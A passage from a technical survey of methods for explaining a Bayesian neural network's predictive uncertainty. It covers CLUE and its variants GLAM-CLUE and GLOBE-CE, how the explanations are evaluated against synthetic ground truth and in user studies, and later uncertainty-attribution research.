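The sum runs over the codes of N uncertain examples. For each code, the program applies the shift, decodes the result and measures its squared distance to the nearest confident example x. Training starts from the difference between the average codes of the two groups and adjusts θ to lower the loss. A larger λθ keeps the shift small, so the explanations stay closer to the originals but remain more uncertain.

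The BNN sorts the training data into confident and uncertain examples, and the shift then moves the uncertain ones towards the confident ones. Training is fast because this loss doesn't include the BNN's uncertainty, but the BNN can still be uncertain about a shifted input that lands near confident examples. Running the BNN once on each output would detect this.

Ley and colleagues trained three versions of GLAM-CLUE on the 4s in MNIST. GLAM 1 used confident 4s from the training data as its targets. GLAM 2 and GLAM 3 used CLUEs of the uncertain 4s, generated with distance weights λx of 0 and 0.03 respectively. GLAM 3 performed best, but the evaluation scored each explanation by its uncertainty plus 0.03 times its distance from the original, which is the same quantity minimised to generate GLAM 3's targets.

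The paper compared these versions with two simpler approaches: adding the difference between the group averages, and replacing the input with its nearest confident training example. Both simpler approaches reached low uncertainty, but their results were much farther from the original input. GLAM-CLUE had a lower total cost than either and performed about as well as CLUE.

GLAM-CLUE was almost 200 times faster than CLUE on MNIST, taking 0.0238 seconds per explanation on a CPU compared with 4.68 seconds. On Credit it was 186 times faster. The simpler approaches were about as fast as GLAM-CLUE, at 0.024 to 0.031 seconds, so the speed comes from avoiding a search for each input. The learned shift improves the quality of the explanations.

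Training GLAM-CLUE took 17.6 seconds on average. It saves about 4.66 seconds per explanation, so it makes up the training time by the fourth explanation (17.6/4.66 ≈ 3.8), provided training needs no CLUEs. If a user first generated 100 CLUEs as targets, at 4.68 seconds each, it would make up the total time by the 105th explanation. Training a separate shift for each of the ten digits without CLUEs would take about 176 seconds, which would be made up by the 38th explanation.

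The BNN classified 98% of GLAM-CLUE's outputs for uncertain 4s as 4s, compared with 87% for CLUE. The results differ because GLAM-CLUE moved the inputs towards confident 4s, while CLUE looked for low uncertainty in any class. If a digit could be a 4 or a 9, a CLUE that turns it into a 9 may be the more informative explanation.

The user also has to decide which group a new input belongs to, and this is hardest when the model is uncertain about the input's class. Ley and colleagues suggest trying the shifts for every class, or for the few most probable classes, and keeping the best result.

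### When a single shift fails

A single shift can't help when uncertain examples lie on different sides of the confident ones. Suppose the latent space has one dimension, the confident examples are at 0 and two uncertain ones are at −2 and 2. Shifting both uncertain examples by 2 moves the first to 0 but the second to 4. If the decoder leaves distances unchanged, the average squared distance to the confident examples after a shift of θ is θ² + 4. This is smallest when θ is 0, so training would produce a shift of 0.

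Ley and colleagues found a related problem in early trials on Synbols, a dataset of synthetic images of characters. Some images had black backgrounds and others had white, so averaging the images of a character largely cancelled it out. Adding the difference between group averages then produced almost incoherent images. They tested only this simple approach, but expect GLAM-CLUE would also need to divide such data into clusters and learn a shift for each. A neural network could learn a more flexible mapping, but it would be harder to interpret as a summary of the group.

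*DifCluE* (Jain, Sangroya and Vig, 2025) similarly uses clustering to explain a model's decisions. It clusters the latent space of a diffusion autoencoder, a newer kind of generative model, to find a direction for each mode within a class.

### GLOBE-CE and later methods

*GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) develops the idea of a shared shift further, but to explain decisions rather than uncertainty. It uses one direction v for a whole group of inputs but lets each input move a different distance along it, from x to x + kv. The method tries many random directions, chooses the one that changes the most decisions, and finds the smallest k that changes the decision for each input. It changes the features directly, without a VAE.

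In that paper, Ley and colleagues criticise earlier fixed shifts, including GLAM-CLUE, because they target training data rather than the model's decision boundary. They also show how to express a shift in a categorical feature as if-then rules. Varying how far each input moves helps when some inputs are farther from the boundary than others, but not when inputs need to move in opposite directions, so Ley and colleagues also test sets of three directions.

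For a neural network trained on HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applicants, GLOBE-CE reversed 93% of the unfavourable decisions with a single direction and took 4.7 seconds. AReS, an earlier method that searches for if-then rules, reversed 5.4% in almost three hours. In a small user study with 16 usable responses, people looked for bias in the changes that two models required of different groups. Seven of the eight GLOBE-CE users correctly described the bias in one model, and four correctly described it in the other. None of the eight AReS users correctly described the bias in either model.

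Later papers question how simple these explanations are, since one direction with many distances can amount to a long list of separate recommendations. *FACEGroup* (2024) reports between 10 and 612 counterfactuals from GLOBE-CE. *GLANCE* (Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2024) instead clusters the inputs and chooses a few fixed changes. When each method was limited to four changes, the main version of GLANCE was better than GLOBE-CE on coverage or cost, and no worse on the other, in 11 of 15 comparisons. The reverse never happened, but GLOBE-CE was faster and always finished within 20 seconds.

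Shared shifts can also produce unrealistic inputs. In one comparison on a wine dataset, *Unifying Perspectives* (2024) reports plausibility scores of 0.06 for GLOBE-CE, 0 for GLANCE and 0.95 for its own method, which accounts for data density. GLAM-CLUE's decoder offers some protection against unrealistic inputs, but a large shift can still reach parts of the latent space that the VAE decodes poorly.

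### Choosing among the three

For a single important case, such as a borderline loan application, ∇-CLUE is usually the best choice because a person can read only a few explanations and they should differ. Generating ten would take roughly 47 seconds at the speed measured for CLUE on MNIST. δ-CLUE suits a user who can run many searches in parallel to see which classes they can reach, because its searches are independent and it needs no diversity weight. At the same speed, 100 searches would take almost eight minutes one after another.

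GLAM-CLUE is better suited to auditing hundreds of inputs that are likely to be uncertain for similar reasons. A user can apply the shift to all of them, measure the BNN's uncertainty on each result, and run ∇-CLUE on the inputs whose uncertainty remains above the threshold. If there are many of these, the user probably needs to split the group.

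## Testing whether the explanations are faithful and useful

CLUE searches for low uncertainty, so a low final entropy is not evidence of a good explanation. The search may have exploited a weakness in the BNN instead of finding what made it uncertain. Antorán and colleagues therefore judge whether an explanation is informative, meaning that it changes the features that really account for the uncertainty, and relevant, meaning that it stays close to the original input and looks like real data. Checking this properly requires knowing the process that generated the data, including each input's true ambiguity.

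### A test with a known truth

Nobody knows that process for real defendants or handwritten digits, so Antorán and colleagues made artificial data from a process they did know. Their test has four steps:

1. Train a generative model on a real dataset and treat it as the truth. They used a VAEAC, a variational autoencoder that can fill in any missing part of an example from the rest. It learns inputs and labels together, so it can also give the probability of each label for any input.
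2. Sample artificial examples from the VAEAC. Use them to train a BNN and any generative model that the explanation method needs.
3. Sample more artificial examples, and explain the ones about which the BNN is uncertain.
4. Use the VAEAC to compute the true label probabilities for each altered input, and to estimate how likely such an input is.

For aleatoric uncertainty, informativeness is the drop in entropy under the VAEAC's label probabilities. Suppose a digit is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, and a method adds specks that make the BNN certain it is a 4. The VAEAC should still give both labels about the same probability, so the method would score close to zero. Epistemic uncertainty is a property of the BNN, so the VAEAC can't provide a true value for it. Antorán and colleagues instead measured how much the BNN's prediction error fell, treating the VAEAC's most probable label as correct.

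"Getting a CLUE: A Method for Explaining Uncertainty Estimates" compares CLUE with two other methods. Local Sensitivity takes one step against the gradient of the uncertainty, which tends to move the input off the data manifold. U-FIDO, the paper's adaptation of an earlier method for explaining predictions, replaces some features with their expected values given the remaining features, as estimated by a VAEAC. It searches for the replacements that lower the uncertainty most, with a penalty to control how many features it replaces.

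Each method has a setting that trades informativeness against closeness to the original input. Antorán and colleagues tried a range of settings, put both quantities on a common scale and kept the setting closest to the ideal of a large reduction in uncertainty with no change to the input. The score is that setting's distance from the ideal, where 0 is best and 1 is worst. Each cell below gives the score for epistemic uncertainty, then for aleatoric uncertainty.

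| Dataset (input dimensions) | Local Sensitivity | CLUE | U-FIDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT (4) | 0.70, 0.67 | 0.52, 0.64 | 0.36, 0.51 |
| COMPAS (7) | 0.71, 0.13 | 0.71, 0.18 | 0.71, 0.31 |
| Wine (11) | 0.69, 0.03 | 0.01, 0.14 | 0.22, 0.02 |
| Credit (23) | 0.63, 0.50 | 0.52, 0.29 | 0.45, 0.63 |
| MNIST (784) | 0.66, 0.68 | 0.26, 0.27 | 0.38, 0.50 |

CLUE and U-FIDO each have the best score in four of the ten comparisons. CLUE is clearly ahead on MNIST, while U-FIDO is ahead on LSAT, which has only four features. Antorán and colleagues suggest that U-FIDO benefits from being able to leave features unchanged, but becomes erratic as the number of features grows.

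A method that returned the input unchanged would score 1/√2, or about 0.71, because it would get the best possible result for closeness but the worst for informativeness. All three methods scored 0.71 for epistemic uncertainty on COMPAS, so none of them did better than leaving the input unchanged. Local Sensitivity did little better than that on MNIST. The scale depends on the largest reduction in uncertainty that CLUE or U-FIDO achieved on each dataset, so a method can score near 0 without removing all the uncertainty.

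A second version of the test uses plausibility instead of closeness to the original. It measures how much less likely the altered input is than the original under the VAEAC. The paper's text reports that CLUE does best in eight of ten comparisons, but in its table CLUE wins six and U-FIDO three, with another three-way tie on COMPAS. CLUE still does better on this version than on the first, and it wins all four comparisons on Credit and MNIST.

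One objection is that ground truth generated by one kind of VAE will favour explanations generated by another. Antorán and colleagues reply that VAEs are flexible enough to build in few assumptions, and that CLUE's VAE models only the inputs, whereas informativeness depends on the labels. They add that U-FIDO also uses a VAE-based model, so it should benefit equally. This is a good defence of the comparison with U-FIDO, whose VAEAC is the same type of model as the one that generated the data. It doesn't cover the comparison with Local Sensitivity, which uses no generative model. Real data may also have features that no VAE reproduces.

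Antorán and colleagues also repeated the comparison on real data, measuring how much each explanation reduced the BNN's own uncertainty and how far it was from the nearest training example. CLUE had the highest ratio of uncertainty reduction to distance on every dataset except Wine, where U-FIDO was slightly ahead (1.24 to 1.19). They regard the similar results as support for the artificial test. The results agree well on MNIST, but on LSAT CLUE did better on the real data and U-FIDO did better on the artificial data. A method can also have a good ratio while barely reducing uncertainty. On COMPAS, CLUE lowered the entropy by an average of only 0.014, when the rejection threshold was 0.2.

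### Can people use the explanations?

Antorán and colleagues also tested whether CLUEs help people predict when a BNN will be uncertain. In each question, participants saw one input labelled as uncertain for the BNN and one labelled as certain, then predicted whether the BNN would be certain about a third. In one COMPAS question, the uncertain example was a white man under 25 who had reoffended before and had one prior conviction. The certain example was an African-American man, also under 25, who had not reoffended and had no prior convictions. The third input was a Hispanic man who also had not reoffended and had no prior convictions.

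Four groups of ten machine-learning graduate students answered 18 questions each, half from LSAT and half from COMPAS. The groups differed only in the certain example they were shown, which came from CLUE, Local Sensitivity, a random draw or a person who had matched the uncertain example with a similar real one ("Human CLUE"). To avoid choosing convenient questions themselves, the researchers had another participant select the test inputs and pair each with a similar uncertain example.

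| Source of the certain example | Correct answers overall | When the BNN was certain about the test input | When it was uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% | 71% | 96.3% |
| Human CLUE | 62.2% | 38% | 92.5% |
| Random | 61.7% | 31% | 100% |
| Local Sensitivity | 52.8% | 21% | 92.5% |

CLUE's advantage comes entirely from the inputs about which the BNN was certain. All four groups did very well on the uncertain inputs, and the group with random examples got every one right. Judging by the percentages, the BNN was certain about ten of the 18 test inputs and uncertain about eight, so a participant who always answered "uncertain" would have scored 44%. The three groups without CLUE tended to give that answer, and they did worse than chance on the certain inputs. This is probably because each test input resembled the uncertain example shown with it. CLUE's examples helped people notice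 when the resemblance was misleading.

A similar real example was hardly more useful than a random one, at 38% against 31% on the certain inputs. Antorán and colleagues suspect that CLUE did better because it can generate a suitable example when the dataset has none.

The differences between CLUE and the other groups all have p-values of about 0.00002 or less. But the statistical test assumes independent answers, and these may not be independent because each person answered 18 questions. Antorán and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that p-values this low are still convincing. A 20-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance differences between the people in each group, but the study is weaker evidence of how CLUE would perform on other datasets or with doctors and loan officers.

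A smaller study used MNIST images and a BNN with known gaps in its training data. The researchers kept only the 4s, 7s and 9s, then deleted forty 7s with a dash through the stem, along with the twelve 7s most similar to each. They did the same for 4s with closed tops. As intended, the BNN had high epistemic uncertainty about such digits in the test set.

Five graduate students saw a set of digits marked as certain or uncertain, and five others saw the same digits with CLUEs for the uncertain ones. On ten new digits, the first group predicted the BNN's uncertainty correctly 67% of the time and the second 88%, a difference of about ten of the fifty answers each group gave. The first group saw no explanations, so another method might have helped as much. Neither study asked people to do the tasks CLUE was meant to support, such as deciding which data to collect or which measurement to check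 again.

### How much each pixel contributes

Users often want a map of the pixels responsible for the uncertainty, and CLUE produces one by subtracting the original image from the counterfactual. Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021) argue in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* that the size of a pixel's change is a poor measure of its contribution. Suppose the entropy is 0.9a + 0.1b, where a and b are pixel values, and both fall from 1 to 0 in the counterfactual. Subtraction gives the two pixels equal weight, although the first accounts for 90% of the uncertainty.

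Their alternative is to change the counterfactual gradually into the original and keep track of which pixels raise the entropy on the way. If δ(α) is the image at stage α, from 0 at the counterfactual to 1 at the original, pixel i receives the score

attrᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂H/∂δᵢ)(dδᵢ/dα) dα

The first factor is the pixel's effect on the entropy at that stage, and the second is how fast the pixel is changing. The scores, 0.9 and 0.1 in the example above, add up to the difference in entropy between the two images.

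Integrated gradients, an established method for explaining predictions, uses the same formula but usually follows a straight line from a black image to the original. The images along that line are unlike the training data, and pixels that are black in the original receive no score. Perez and colleagues instead start from a counterfactual that has the same predicted class and almost no uncertainty. They draw a straight line in a VAE's latent space from the counterfactual's code to the code that best reproduces the original, and decode the points along it into realistic images. A short final segment in pixel space corrects the remaining reconstruction error.

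To test the maps, they blurred the pixels with the highest scores first and recorded the largest share of the entropy that this removed. The table gives the average share once 5% of the pixels were blurred for the two sets of small greyscale images, and once 10% were blurred for photographs of faces.

| Classification task | CLUE | Integrated gradients, plain background | Integrated gradients, counterfactual start | Perez and colleagues' latent path |
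|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.289 | 0.508 | 0.872 | 0.866 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.076 | 0.196 | 0.431 | 0.386 |
| Smiles | 0.031 | 0.085 | 0.215 | 0.389 |
| Arched eyebrows | 0.050 | 0.104 | 0.244 | 0.278 |
| Bags under the eyes | 0.010 | 0.131 | 0.179 | 0.233 |

CLUE did worse than even the plain version of integrated gradients on every task. The test is somewhat unfair to CLUE because blurring can't add missing strokes, which is one of CLUE's strengths. But integrated gradients with a counterfactual start has much the same disadvantage and still removed 87% of the entropy on MNIST, so the unfairness can't explain most of the gap.

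Starting integrated gradients from a counterfactual raised its MNIST result from 0.508 to 0.872, so the counterfactual itself was useful. The weak step is subtracting the counterfactual from the input, because the difference also includes the VAE's reconstruction errors. CLUE can still show a user what a less ambiguous input would look like, but a path method is better for ranking the pixels.

### CLUE as a method for changing decisions

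Two results together give only weak evidence that GLAM-CLUE matches the state of the art in counterfactual explanation. Ley and colleagues found it about as good as CLUE, but they compared the two methods on uncertainty about images. CLUE kept its changes small overall in the CARLA benchmark, but that benchmark measured success at changing decisions on tabular data.

A later comparison is less favourable to CLUE. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose generating counterfactuals for decisions by raising the probability of a desired class while keeping both kinds of uncertainty low. One of their four baselines is the version of CLUE in the CARLA software library. They tested all the methods on nine tabular datasets with three kinds of ensemble, each of 20 neural networks.

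Sokol and colleagues report that CLUE found counterfactuals in only three of the 27 combinations. On COMPAS, it gave the desired class a higher probability than the three baselines that ignore uncertainty (0.66, against 0.61 for the best of them), but it changed every feature. In one of its two results on a customer churn dataset, the average distance from the original input was 3,896, compared with about 7 for Growing Spheres, a simple method that searches outwards from the input.

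These failures are a reason not to use CLUE for changing decisions, but they are weaker evidence against its explanations of uncertainty, which don't aim for a particular class. Sokol and colleagues also removed all categorical features from the data, such as the charge in the COMPAS example.

### The move to uncertainty attribution

Most newer research in this area scores the input features instead of producing altered inputs. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, call uncertainty attribution the predominant approach and describe CLUE as one of the first methods for explaining predictive uncertainty. Their experiments leave out CLUE and cover methods that explain each of a network's varying predictions separately, then score a feature by how much its importance varies across those explanations.

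They applied eight measures to these methods on Wine and MNIST. One, feature flipping, replaces the highest-scoring features and tracks the model's uncertainty, similar to Perez and colleagues' blurring test. Two others measure conveyance, Schiller and colleagues' term for how reliably a known source of uncertainty shows up in the scores. The first pushes a feature far outside its normal range and checks whether it moves up the ranking. The second compares the scores with a mathematical approximation of how uncertainty spreads through the network.

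Schiller and colleagues found that a measure's ranking of inputs by how well they were explained often changed with the attribution method. The average rank correlation between methods was below 0.5 in 12 of 16 cases. For feature flipping, it was 0.82 on Wine but 0.04 on MNIST. The two conveyance measures also had almost no relation to each other, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.09 on Wine. The researchers don't regard either result as a failure in itself, because different methods and measures may capture different things.

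Feature flipping can also add uncertainty instead of removing it, because replacing a feature can create an input unlike the training data. Blurring can have the same effect, and Perez and colleagues found that heavy blurring lowered the results of every method. In their comparison, CLUE's maps were poor guides to which pixels to blur, but a different measure could rank the methods differently.

To adapt a conveyance test for CLUE, a researcher could take an input the model is confident about, corrupt one feature until the model becomes uncertain, and check whether CLUE changes that feature back. This would test the explanation against a known cause of uncertainty without blurring anything.

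In 2025, Jingyi Sun and colleagues used a related idea to test an unrelated method also called CLUE (Conflict-and-Agreement-aware Language-model Uncertainty Explanations). This method explains in words why a language model is uncertain when checking a factual claim, by pointing to passages of evidence that conflict or agree. To test whether the explanations are faithful, the researchers inserted a word into the text and measured how much the model's entropy changed. Faithful explanations should mention the inserted word more often when it changes the entropy more.
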